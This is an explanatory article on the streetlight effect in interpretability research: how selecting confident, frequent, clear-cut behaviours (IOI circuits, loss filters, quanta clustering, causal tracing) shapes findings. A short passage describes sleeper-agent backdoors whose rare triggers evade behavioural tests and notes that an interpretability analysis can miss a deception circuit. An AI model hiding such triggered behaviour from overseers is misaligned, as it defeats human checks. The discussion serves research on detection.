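# The streetlight effect in interpretability: what is missed by studying only confident, frequent and clear-cut model behaviours

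## How interpretability studies choose what to explain, and why the choice is criticised

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Most of this work concerns language models, and nearly all of it starts with a researcher choosing which of a model's behaviours to explain. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, whether or not the thing sought is there. The name comes from an old joke, also told as a folk tale about Nasreddin, in which a drunk man looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is there, although he lost them in the park. Since about 2022, interpretability researchers have applied the name to their own choice of behaviours. They worry that they are explaining the behaviours that are easy to explain and then treating them as a fair sample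 of what models do.

### From a prediction to a circuit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats. A loss of 0.1 nats means the model gave that token a probability of about 90%, a loss of 1 nat means about 37%, and a loss of 5 nats means about 0.7%. A low loss means the model was confident and right. If the model was confident and wrong, giving 95% to some other token, its loss is at least about 3 nats.

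Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. It has been a standard test case since *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained much of how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

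The model is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers read. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into logits, one raw score per token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the outputs of the heads and MLPs are summed, a researcher can ask how much any one of them mattered.

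A feature is a direction in these activations that stands for something recognisable in the input or output. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. It consists of some of the heads, MLPs or features and the connections between them.

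To test whether a part matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes its activation, by setting it to zero or to an average over some reference text. Patching puts in the activation that the same part had on a different prompt. For the Mary sentence that prompt might be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", where no single name is the obvious answer. In a survey from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect of a set of parts S on an input x roughly as follows:

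effect of S on x = M(x) − M(x, with the activations of S replaced)

Here M is a score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A large positive effect means that the parts in S raised the score. To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the full model's behaviour on the task remains. All these measurements depend on prompts, replacement activations and a score that the researcher chooses.

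### Where the choice of data enters

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual circuit study into five steps: define a task, split the model into parts, find the parts that matter, describe what those parts do, and validate the result.

Researchers mostly choose what to explain when they define the task. They pick something the model can do and build a dataset on which the model does it. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random single-token names, places and objects. Rai and colleagues advise newcomers to choose a behaviour on which the model scores highly, because a low score suggests that the mechanism is missing or poorly formed. This is good advice for getting a result, but it excludes whatever the model does unreliably before anyone has examined the mechanism.

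Interpretability studies split a model into parts, which may be attention heads and MLPs or the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites activations as sums of a few features out of many. The latents depend on the text used to train the dictionary, so the choice of parts is not always purely architectural. Wang and colleagues used attention heads and left the MLPs alone. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little damage, but knocking out all the later MLPs left the model unable to do the task. The behaviour therefore depends on components that their circuit does not describe.

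Which parts of a model appear important depends on the comparison text. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a companion post by the same team, describes an early version of the work that ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages over the task's own sentences. Heads that detect a repeated name then seemed to matter little. The averages did not carry which name was repeated, but they still carried the fact that one was, and the rest of the model could use that. The team switched to averages over sentences with three different names, which remove this information too.

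The score has a similar influence, because researchers who search for whatever raises it tend to pass over attention heads that push against the right answer and heads that take over only when others fail. Sharkey and colleagues list both omissions among the pipeline's known weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues found heads of both kinds in this one small task.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, or 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position, and described it in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John". A final group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) argues that every circuit known at that time in a real-world language model had required researchers to specify a full algorithm in advance. That seems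 too strong for this circuit, because Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and met several surprises. They did, however, pick the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it. Newer methods relax the requirement. Researchers can produce an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt, without specifying an algorithm beforehand, but they still have to choose the prompt.

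Researchers mostly validate a circuit on the same text that they used to define the task. Wang and colleagues tested theirs for faithfulness, completeness (whether the circuit includes every part that the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether it includes any part that the task does not need), and reported that it fails the hardest of these tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance. That percentage applies to the behaviour as the dataset defines it, so it can be high even if the dataset covers only a small part of what the model does.

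### The objection and where it came from

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues ended their list of faults in this pipeline with "Streetlight Interpretability". They argue that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard circuit discovery would be on an arbitrary task. In support, they cite 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues as a less successful attempt to find arbitrary circuits. Their criticism is about difficulty, and they do not claim in this passage that the published circuits are wrong or that anything dangerous lies outside them.

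The indirect-object team were the first to make this criticism, calling their own work "streetlight interpretability" in their companion post. They thought their task was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. They had wanted a "crisp, algorithmic task" because a behaviour made of discrete steps is more likely to correspond to discrete components in the network, and to come from a single circuit rather than an ensemble of them. They suspected that most language-model behaviours instead consist of huge numbers of correlations and heuristics, spread over many components that each contribute a little. They found such diffuse computation themselves when they tried to trace what drives the heads that steer attention away from "John".

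The preference persists even in research on errors. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the Mary and John prompts, because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right, which left about a fifth to examine as failures. In a survey of the whole field late in 2026, Barez and colleagues still complain of cherry-picking. They say researchers often report results on carefully selected examples or on capabilities where a method does well, and may leave out failures and coverage figures.

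In a comment on the companion post, one reviewer defended the focus on good performance, arguing that a full account of a model's outputs would have to explain noise as well. By that standard, researchers would have to explain even an untrained network that does nothing interesting. But the reviewer granted that this defence depends on the purpose, because explaining a model's successes is not enough for someone who wants to understand how it fails.

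### Confident, frequent and clear-cut

A behaviour can be "easy" in several ways, which discussions of the streetlight effect often conflate. A prediction is confident if the model assigns a high probability to one token. A behaviour is frequent if the situations that call for it are common in the text the model processes. It is clear-cut if people agree on the right answer and can state a short rule that produces it.

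When Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did their work, invited the public to suggest more behaviours to study in GPT-2 small, it asked separately for something close to each of three qualities: frequent, clear-cut and confident. The behaviour should occur in the training text, ideally in a form regular enough for a text-search pattern to find every instance. A simple rule should give the answer, ideally one that could be written as a Python function. GPT-2 small should already follow the rule, although the expected answer did not have to get the highest probability. Completing "Big Government Agency (" with "BGA" was among the behaviours that fitted best.

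A behaviour can be clear-cut without being confident, as in the Mary and John task. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The rest presumably went to other words that can follow "gave a drink to", such as "the" or "his". An average probability of 49% implies an average loss of at least 0.7 nats. A filter that kept only predictions with a loss under 0.1 nats would discard at least 45% of these sentences, even though the task is one of the field's standard examples of a crisp task.

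Language models often predict the word after "The" at the start of a sentence. Hundreds of nouns and adjectives could come next, so the prediction is not clear-cut and is usually not confident.

A model's behaviour can be both confident and rare. A sleeper agent, for example, is a model trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. It can produce its hidden behaviour with near certainty when the trigger appears, but if the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, even a large sample of everyday prompts may contain no instance of that behaviour.

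### Three claims inside one objection

People who invoke the streetlight effect may be claiming that researchers select confident, frequent and clear-cut behaviours to study, that this selection changes which mechanisms they find, or that the mechanisms they miss matter for safety. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the next.

Circuit researchers' own statements are nearly conclusive evidence that they select which behaviours to explain. Redwood published its criteria, and Rai and colleagues teach similar ones to beginners. It is less clear how much of a model's behaviour each criterion excludes. Methods that start without a task, such as feature dictionaries, may also select in ways that nobody wrote down.

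It is harder to establish whether selection changes the findings. Selection would do little harm if behaviours that are hard to study used the same mechanisms as those that are easy to study. Rai and colleagues discuss a version of this idea called universality, in which similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. But if researchers choose algorithmic tasks because such tasks tend to produce discrete components, the discrete components they report partly reflect that choice. The methods may also favour discrete components. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that forcing a model's activity into a few clean components can remove parts of the true mechanism that do not fit a sparse pattern. The most direct test would be to compare the mechanisms behind selected and unselected inputs in the same model.

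Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after an analysis that covered 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%, so they recommend a narrower claim, such as that the team found no such circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. Plenty of rare or diffuse behaviour is surely harmless, but sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden backdoor, make the concern more concrete because standard behavioural tests can miss what they do. Examining a model's internals may help. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the hidden behaviour from a model's activations, although those researchers already knew that the models they were testing contained a backdoor.

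## Keeping only the tokens a model predicts confidently

Researchers can list a model's skills automatically, without choosing a task, and still face the streetlight problem. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of this kind but applies it only to tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats (about 90% probability). The paper states this threshold and the reasons for it, so readers can work out fairly exactly what it excludes.

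### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues hypothesise that what a language model learns breaks down into discrete modules, which they call quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might carry out a short algorithm. They also suppose that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it, that larger models have more of them, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law. If all this is right, anyone who could list a network's quanta would largely understand the network. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, is a first attempt at part of that list.

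They used the smallest model in the Pythia family, a series of open models from EleutherAI. It has 19 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back. They ran it on held-out text from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and kept only tokens with a loss under 0.1 nats. They then dropped any token that completes a three-token sequence found earlier in the same context, because a model can predict it by copying, which is known as induction. Induction is so common that it might have crowded out other skills, and the method had grouped such tokens badly in early experiments. They took 10,000 of the remaining tokens.

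For each token they computed the gradient of the loss. This is a long list of numbers, one per parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss on that token would change if that parameter changed slightly. For a token y_i that follows the context x_i, in a model f with parameters θ, the gradient and its normalised version are:

g_i = ∇_θ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

ĝ_i = g_i / |g_i|

Normalising scales every gradient to length one, so only its direction counts. Without this step, a token predicted with 91% probability would weigh far more than one predicted with 99.9%, because the loss gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty.

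The reasoning behind the method is that a model which uses one module to predict two different tokens should have similar gradients for the parameters in that module on both occasions. Parameters in irrelevant modules should have gradients near zero. Michaud and colleagues call this proxy crude. To compare two tokens, they took the cosine of the angle between the gradients and converted it to an angular similarity:

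C_ij = ĝ_i · ĝ_j

Ĉ_ij = 1 − arccos(C_ij) / π

The result is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as points joined by links of strength Ĉ_ij and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups. Michaud and colleagues show results for 400 groups, with an average of 25 tokens each.

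Many of the clusters were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually grouped by a recognisable reason for the prediction and not just by the shared output. A few followed more abstract rules. In one, the model continues numerical sequences, so the predicted tokens differ but the skill looks the same. Another contains line breaks in text with lines of roughly fixed width. A repeat of the exercise on a model trained on simple children's stories used a looser threshold of one bit (a probability of at least 50%). Its clusters included "time" after "Once upon a" and the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day".

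They also tried the method on artificial data made up of 500 known subtasks. On average, two samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients than two from different subtasks, which is decent evidence that gradients carry information about mechanisms. But every sample in that dataset belongs to exactly one subtask, and the network's loss on the chosen samples was close to zero, neither of which is guaranteed with natural text.

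### From clusters to thousands of circuits

A cluster gives examples of a skill but does not explain how the network carries it out. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added that step in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Michaud co-authored. They used the same small model, which they call Pythia-70M because they count the embeddings, and kept tokens with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. A loss of 0.3 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 74%. Their rule against copying was stricter, and excluded any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text.

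They tried clustering on several kinds of information, including activations, sparse autoencoder latents and each latent's estimated effect on the output. With gradients, they scaled up to 100,000 tokens. Spectral clustering is impractical at that size, so they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection and used k-means, which assigns every item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

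For each cluster, they then searched for a circuit made of latents, scoring each latent by how much setting it to zero raised the loss on the correct token. Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients instead. They averaged these estimates over the cluster and kept the latents with the largest effects. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone writing a task template, but they describe evaluating the clusters and circuits as an open problem.

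Examining individual circuits showed that two clusters that had looked like single skills each combined more than one mechanism. One cluster contained predictions of "to" before an infinitive. Some latents promote "to" directly after words that can take an infinitive, as in "They were excited to", while others promote it after the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". The other cluster contained number sequences. General latents promote the next item in many kinds of sequence, while narrower ones activate on a repeated pattern such as "Chapter 3 … Chapter" and carry the 3 forward so that a successor latent can turn it into a 4.

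The examples in the "to" cluster suggest that different sentences rely on different mechanisms, which a finer clustering might separate. In the number cluster, two mechanisms work together on the same token, so no grouping of tokens could separate them.

The number cluster also shows that filtering out a type of token does not always exclude the mechanism behind it. Marks and colleagues removed tokens that a model could predict by copying, yet they still found copying latents, because the model copies the 3 as a step in predicting the 4. Some of the mechanisms behind uncertain predictions may likewise be visible in confident ones, though this has to be shown case by case.

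### What a threshold of 0.1 nats removes

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and became more common as the models grew, but they contributed very little to the mean loss. Most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (about 3.5 to 6.9 nats), depending on the model. At those losses, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 3% to 0.1%.

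An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens is split into four groups, and every token within a group has the same loss. The first group has 300 tokens with a loss of 0.05 nats each, or 15 nats in total. The last has 250 tokens with a loss of 5 nats each, or 1,250 nats in total. The loss over all four groups is 2,215 nats, a mean of about 2.2 nats per token.

| Loss per token | Probability of actual token | Share of tokens | Total loss | Share of loss | Share of improvement over baseline |
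|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 95% | 30% | 15 nats | 0.7% | 44% |
| 1 nat | 37% | 20% | 200 nats | 9.0% | 25% |
| 3 nats | 5% | 25% | 750 nats | 33.9% | 21% |
| 5 nats | 0.7% | 25% | 1,250 nats | 56.4% | 10% |

A filter at 0.1 nats keeps only the first row, which contains 30% of the tokens and less than 1% of the loss. The real proportions will differ, but tokens below the threshold can add at most 0.1 nats to the mean loss, however many there are.

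The filter discards less than 99% of what the model does, because loss measures only what the model fails to predict. A token with a loss of 0.05 nats may be one of the model's greatest successes, if a cruder predictor would have had a much higher loss on it. The last column of the table therefore compares the model with a baseline that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. If we assume for simplicity that this baseline has a loss of 7 nats in every group, the model's loss is 6.95 nats lower than the baseline's on each token in the first group and 2 nats lower on each token in the last.

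By this measure, the filter discards 56% of what the model gained from reading the context. This measure is probably fairer, since a mechanism that raises the correct word's probability from 0.1% to 5% has substantially improved the prediction, even though the final loss is still 3 nats. The threshold excludes all such partial improvements.

Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model because their method takes a lot of compute, and this narrows the sample further. If models learn the most useful quanta first, as they propose, the smallest model should have few skills beyond the most common ones. A larger model would put more tokens under the threshold and might reveal less common skills among them.

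### One skill per token, or many

Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens with very low loss partly because they had an intuition that these are more likely to be monogenic, meaning that the prediction depends on a single quantum. For a polygenic token, many quanta each improve the prediction a little. The terms come from genetics, where a monogenic trait depends on one gene and a polygenic trait on many.

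They looked at how the loss on individual tokens changes as models get larger, to distinguish tokens that depend on one quantum from polygenic tokens, which depend on several. For some tokens the loss falls sharply at one size, as one would expect if the larger model had just acquired the one quantum that matters. More often it improves at several sizes. They conclude that most tokens appear to be polygenic, with a spectrum between the extremes, and concede that clustering rests on the "likely unrealistic" assumption that each token depends on a single quantum.

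Under this assumption, suppose that two mechanisms contribute equally to the prediction of a polygenic token and that their gradients, a and b, are at right angles. The token's normalised gradient is then (a + b)/√2. Its cosine with either mechanism alone is 1/√2 and its angular similarity is 0.75, so there is no good basis for placing the token in one group rather than the other. With 100 equal mechanisms, the cosine drops to 0.1 and the similarity to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of unrelated gradients. Tokens that draw on the same mixture would still resemble one another, so a cluster can look coherent and yet contain several mechanisms, as Marks and colleagues found.

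The evidence for polygenic tokens is open to question. Michaud and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. They suggest training several models of each size from different random starting points to see whether the average loss still falls abruptly. The classification also assumes that there are discrete quanta to count. They say the idea that everything a model learns is discrete is probably their "riskiest assumption", and acknowledge that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many hidden steps. On that view, most tokens would not depend on many separate skills, and a list of skills would be the wrong description.

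### Whether a badly predicted token has a mechanism

The other reason for the filter is harder to dispute: a method that groups tokens by mechanism cannot sensibly group a token that the model has no working mechanism for predicting. If a model assigns 0.1% to the right word because it lacks some piece of knowledge, there may be no mechanism to find.

This justifies keeping the confident tokens, but it does not show that the model uses no mechanism on the rest. Loss can be high for at least three reasons: the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it applies a mechanism that gives a confident wrong answer, or the text is unpredictable.

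A text might report many fair coin tosses, each as "The coin came up heads" or "The coin came up tails". A model that gives "heads" and "tails" 50% each predicts the outcome as well as possible, and to do so it must recognise that the sentence reports a coin toss. Its loss on the outcome is still 0.69 nats every time, so all of these tokens fail the filter, whether the threshold is 0.1 or 0.3 nats.

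Lifting the threshold would not solve the problem, because loss gradients behave badly on such tokens. The gradient with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list that has a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere. For the coin, with "heads" in first place and "tails" in second, this gives:

"heads" follows: (0.5 − 1, 0.5) = (−0.5, 0.5)

"tails" follows: (0.5, 0.5 − 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

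The two gradients point in opposite directions. If the context is otherwise identical, the gradients for all the model's parameters are also opposite, and the angular similarity is 0. The method therefore treats the two cases as maximally different, even though the model performed exactly the same computation in both. This hardly arises for near-certain predictions, because the likely token is nearly always the one that follows. The filter thus excludes most cases of this error, but the error comes from using loss gradients and is no evidence about which tokens have mechanisms.

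### Splitting the weights instead of sorting the tokens

To find the mechanisms behind uncertain predictions, researchers need a method that does not depend on the actual next token and that allows several mechanisms to contribute at once. Parameter decomposition meets both requirements. It splits the model's weights into pieces and estimates which pieces are necessary at each token.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an early version of the approach, which trained a set of components to add up to the original network and allowed only a few to be active on each example. It also describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, a relative of the gradient method that reconstructs each sample's gradient from a few learned directions, so a sample can draw on several directions instead of belonging to one cluster. This technique uses the gradient of a divergence, which measures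 how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the component approach needs and made it less sensitive to its settings, but still worked with toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first to decompose a whole language model.

They write each weight matrix W in the model as a sum:

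W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It reads one direction, V_c, from the incoming activations and writes along one direction, U_c. The remainder Δ should be small. A second network estimates a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. If g_c is 0, removing the subcomponent should not change the output.

To enforce this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between g_c and 1 and trains the decomposition to keep the output close to the original model's. It chooses some factors at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that moves the output furthest from the original model's. A penalty keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

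Closeness here depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not on which token actually comes next. If the model spreads its prediction over twenty words, the decomposition has to reproduce that spread. Tokens the model predicts with uncertainty count in the training along with those it predicts confidently.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average token needed 205, or about 2%. They then traced individual predictions in detail:

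| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss | Subcomponents kept, adversarial test | Subcomponents kept, simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | her | 0.586 | 0.53 nats | 150 | 6 |
| The prince lost | his | 0.512 | 0.67 nats | 160 | 6 |
| `< u , v` | `>` | 0.547 | 0.60 nats | 158 | 14 |

All of these tokens would fail both the 0.1-nat and 0.3-nat filters, yet researchers can partly describe the mechanisms behind all of them. In the princess sentence, one pathway carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". Another responds to the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. Removing one subcomponent from the first pathway changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

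In the bracket example, removing two subcomponents lowers the probability of the angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. Much of the difference goes to other closing symbols, so the part of the computation that predicts some closing symbol seems to survive. The model already favours the angle bracket one step earlier, after `< u`, but with a probability of only 0.119 (a loss of 2.1 nats). The graph for that prediction has a similar structure, with 162 subcomponents. A few examples cannot establish how common such mechanisms are at low confidence, but they do show that predictions with a loss above 0.3 nats can have them.

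They also suggest that many parts contribute to each prediction, although 150 subcomponents are not 150 separate skills. Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, so even a simple mechanism will usually need several. Some subcomponents do generic work on nearly every token, such as directing attention to recent words. The princess and prince graphs share 95 subcomponents at the same positions.

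The number of subcomponents a prediction seems to need depends heavily on the test. Using simple masking, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set that predicts "her" when all the other subcomponents are removed at once. Six were enough, and they raised the probability from 0.586 to 0.895. But when an adversarial search chose which of the other subcomponents to remove and which to leave partly active, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the graph of 150 subcomponents, it fell only to 0.443. They conclude that small circuits found by simple masking can badly understate what a model uses, and they think this applies to a large share of published circuit work.

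The larger figure, 150, is also open to dispute. They acknowledge that a strict enough adversary can exploit random interference from practically unused circuitry, and they have no settled rule for how much robustness to require. Six looks too few for a full account of the pronoun, and some of the 150 may matter only under contrived combinations of ablations.

The researchers also select for confidence later, when they build a graph for one prediction by searching for subcomponents that give the chosen word a high probability. The original decomposition preserves the model's uncertainty, but pruning it to the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to almost 1. The graph therefore helps to explain why the model predicts "her", but not why it gives about 41% to other words.

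The decomposition is also incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the subcomponents rated important, its mean loss rose from 2.71 nats to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. An average increase of that size could reflect slightly worse predictions everywhere or serious failures on a minority of tokens. The researchers also still had to choose by hand which predictions to trace. When they edited the model's weights, they chose emoticons because a handful of subcomponents seemed to handle only those, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

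## What models do when they recall, use a shortcut or guess

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised her birthplace, or because the name looks Swedish. Both routes give the right answer, so a study that keeps every correct prediction will mix them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces datasets called PRISM that separate memorised facts from shortcuts and guesses, and compares what happens inside the same model in each case. It is probably the most direct test so far of whether confident and unsure predictions use the same mechanism, and it re-examines an influential 2022 finding about where models store facts.

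### Causal tracing and the fact-recall result

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of patching. The researcher runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". The first run is normal, and the researcher records all the activations. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually ruins the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activation h at one token position and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" is P in the first run, P* in the second and P*(h) in the third, then:

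total effect of the noise = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. An activation that raised it to 0.6 would have an indirect effect of 0.599.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model's output comes from there. At the last subject token, restoring the outputs of about ten adjacent MLPs recovered 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

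*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* concludes that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about the subject when the model reaches the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. As support, it reports an edit to the weights of a single MLP that made the model associate the Space Needle with Paris. The edit is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that finding where a model stores a fact may be a different question from finding where an edit works.

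They kept only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed with the correct answer, which doesn't ensure that the model was confident. The correct answer's average probability was 27%, so a filter at 0.1 nats would discard at least 70% of the prompts. Their appendix includes what they call a typical low-confidence trace, in which no group of MLPs within the subject's name was decisive. The model seemed to rely on the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt to guess that the person played the piano.

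### What the correct answers contained

Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 prompts in this dataset, CounterFact, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They tested for two main shortcuts. To see if the wording alone suggests the answer, they replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checked whether the same answer was still among the model's top ten predictions. To see if the name alone suggests it, they asked the model which country or city the name is common in.

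They flagged 510 prompts this way, with 335 flagged for the wording, 155 for the name and 20 for both. They also judged 365 facts unlikely to be in the model's memory, because the subject scored under 1,000 on a measure of Wikipedia page views in 2019. The two groups share 172 prompts, so 703 of the 1,209 are doubtful for at least one reason. About 40% of the prompts (478) concern a reasonably well-known subject and show no sign of a shortcut.

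These counts are rough and could err in either direction. The tests show that a shortcut was available but not whether the model used it, and a model may well have memorised the birthplace of someone with a Swedish name. CounterFact also has only one prompt per fact, so Saynova and colleagues could not test for guesses, and some of the 478 may be guesses.

Some prompts are more clearly unsuitable. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the right answer more likely. One prompt contains the phrase "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" whoever the subject is. Eight contain the word "not". One of these, about Louis Bonaparte, includes the phrase "is not the language of the", and the dataset lists "French" as the correct completion.

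### Four kinds of prediction

PRISM sorts predictions by three criteria. The first is whether the model is completing a fact at all, which requires a prompt with a subject and a relation, and a prediction of the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks where someone was born. The second is whether the prediction is confident. Saynova and colleagues count a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. The third is whether the model could have used a shortcut instead of memory.

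| Kind of prediction | How the researchers selected it | Example from GPT-2 XL | Where restoring activations helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct and confident, well-known subject, no shortcut found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token |
| Shortcut | Confident, invented subject, one type of shortcut found | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | No position stands out |
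| Guess | Answer appears for only one paraphrase, obscure subject | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | Late layers at the prompt's last token |

The invented subjects are useful because a model cannot have memorised facts about people who do not exist. Only exact recall clearly reproduced the 2022 result, and it did so strongly. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave essentially the same results.

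A second method, attention knockout, stops the prompt's last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, here in nine adjacent layers at a time. A large drop in the answer's probability means the model needed information from those tokens. Geva and colleagues had used this method on CounterFact in 2023.

| Prompts | Largest drop when blocking the subject | Largest drop when blocking other tokens |
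|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (2023 result) | 60% | 45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Shortcut | None on average | About 20% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

The 2023 figures fall between those for recall and those for guesses, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that they are averages of the two. The shortcut row also combines opposite effects, since blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers suggested by a name but raised that of answers suggested by the wording.

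The differences also show up in individual predictions. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the kind of prediction from its causal tracing results alone. It was right 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly classified only 138 of 250 guesses and labelled most of the others as shortcuts or ordinary text. The four kinds are probably regions of a continuum rather than four separate mechanisms.

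### How the average came to look like recall

Saynova and colleagues then averaged the results over a mixture of 330 recall prompts, 340 shortcut prompts and 330 guesses. The average peaked at the middle-layer MLPs, reproducing the 2022 conclusion, although 67% of the prompts do not support it when examined separately.

This can happen because an indirect effect is a difference between probabilities, and a prediction with a low probability has little to lose or regain. In an invented example, restoring the activation at the subject's last token gives these results:

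| Prompt | Normal | With noise | Restored | Indirect effect | Share of lost probability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 60% |
| Guess A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 10% |
| Guess B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 10% |

The average indirect effect is 0.102, and 98% of it comes from the recall prompt, so the average would barely change if the two guesses had followed any other pattern.

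One remedy is to divide each indirect effect by the total effect, as in the last column, which puts every prompt on the same scale. Saynova and colleagues did this in their main results. Normalising weakened the peak in the mixture but did not remove it, because a strong pattern in a third of the prompts can still outweigh weak or scattered patterns in the rest. In the example, recall still accounts for three quarters of the normalised average.

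The results of Saynova and colleagues undermine the assumption that a model that gets a fact right has looked it up. They do not refute the claim about MLPs, which holds up better on pure recall than it did on the original data. The researchers also do not claim that this mixture matches the prompts used in 2022.

### Limits of the comparison, and newer models

PRISM's recall prompts differ from its guesses in more than confidence. The model also answers them correctly, and they concern well-known subjects, while the guesses concern obscure ones. Any of these differences could affect the mechanism. The shortcut prompts pass the same confidence test but show no peak at the middle-layer MLPs, so a confident answer by this measure does not guarantee recall.

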